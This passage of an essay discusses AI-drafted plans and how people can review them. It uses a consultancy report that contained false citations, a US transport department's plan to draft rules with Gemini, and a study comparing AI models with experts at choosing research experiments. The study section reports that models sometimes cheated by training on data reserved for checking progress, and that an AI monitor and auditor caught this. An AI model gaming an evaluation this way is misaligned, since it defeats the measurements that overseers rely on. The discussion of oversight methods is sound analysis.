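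The comparison with staff supports AI drafting much more strongly in an organisation that keeps its other checks than in one that removes them because it now has an AI. The comparison also shouldn't make drafting by staff sound better than it was, since plenty of ministers have signed plans that nobody had read properly.

### Two government cases

In May 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a plan for its health workforce, which it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for almost C$1.6 million. That November, the Independent, a news outlet in the province, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations, including some to research papers that don't exist. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, but not to write the report.

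By that account, people wrote the plan, so it isn't an AI-drafted plan in the full sense. Its drafter had a contract and a reputation to protect, yet the false citations still got through, so accountability evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the work. The case can't show that using AI made the province's officials less careful, because the public doesn't know what they checked or what they would have caught in a plan written without AI. The false citations also don't prove that the recommendations were wrong.

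In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on a still-unpublished aviation rule. Officials hoped to produce drafts far more quickly. According to meeting notes that ProPublica described, the department's general counsel told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect, only good enough.

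This case is about volume and standards. Reading a safety rule carefully takes as long as it did before, however quickly Gemini drafts it. But the reporting covers what officials intended, so it isn't evidence that any rule turned out worse or that staff checked the AI's drafts less closely than they would a colleague's. US agencies also usually have to publish proposed rules for public comment, so outsiders have a chance to find mistakes before a rule takes effect. In Newfoundland and Labrador, journalists found the false citations months after the government released the plan.

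### When the planner is better than the reviewer

Reviewers have usually known at least as much as the people whose plans they check, or have been able to consult someone who did. But in some fields AI now plans better than the experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Each of eight tasks set a research problem and allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code.

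The study recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, to do the same job under the same limits. It compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed roughly 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

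Nobody in this study had to approve the model's plans, so it doesn't measure oversight, but it does illustrate the problem. A typical researcher who replaces Opus 5.5's next experiment with one she prefers will probably slow the work down. People who edited an AI assistant's everyday plans made the good ones worse, even though they could understand the tasks, such as exchanging currency.

She can still check a lot. A chess arbiter can spot an illegal move even when both players are stronger than she is. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an AI monitor read every proposed experiment before it ran to enforce the rules of the test, which didn't require judging whether the experiment was clever. Afterwards, an AI auditor searched each attempt for cheating, and the researchers confirmed every submission it flagged before discarding any. The most common violation was training on data that the rules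 reserved for checking progress. A person can confirm that without being a brilliant researcher, once something has pointed her to it.

A strong planner can be careless in ways that a weaker one can spot. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment, so it couldn't tell a small improvement from luck. A reviewer could insist on repeats without knowing which experiment to run next.

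She can also ask the planner for predictions. When the researchers made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, spend more time thinking between experiments, it often wrote down the result it expected and the conditions under which it would give up. A reviewer who couldn't have made those predictions can still compare them with what happened, and trust the planner less if it keeps being wrong. She shouldn't expect perfect predictions, because in a separate test the best models closed only about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

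The manager is also still responsible for judging the purpose of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models problems to solve and didn't test whether the models could choose problems worth solving. A reviewer can ask who benefits from a plan, what the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it. The manager could ask the same questions about a rota from an AI that schedules staff better than she does.

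A less able reviewer can't tell whether the planner overlooked a better experiment or left out a step whose absence only an expert would notice. Her best substitute is to check results that someone other than the planner has measured. In TasteVal, the models never saw the data that decided their final scores. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose results were quick and easy to measure. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 times the best expert's to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so the lower figure understates how the model compares with them. If the pattern holds, an AI's plans are least dependable where success is hard to measure, which is also where a reviewer who relies on results has the least evidence.
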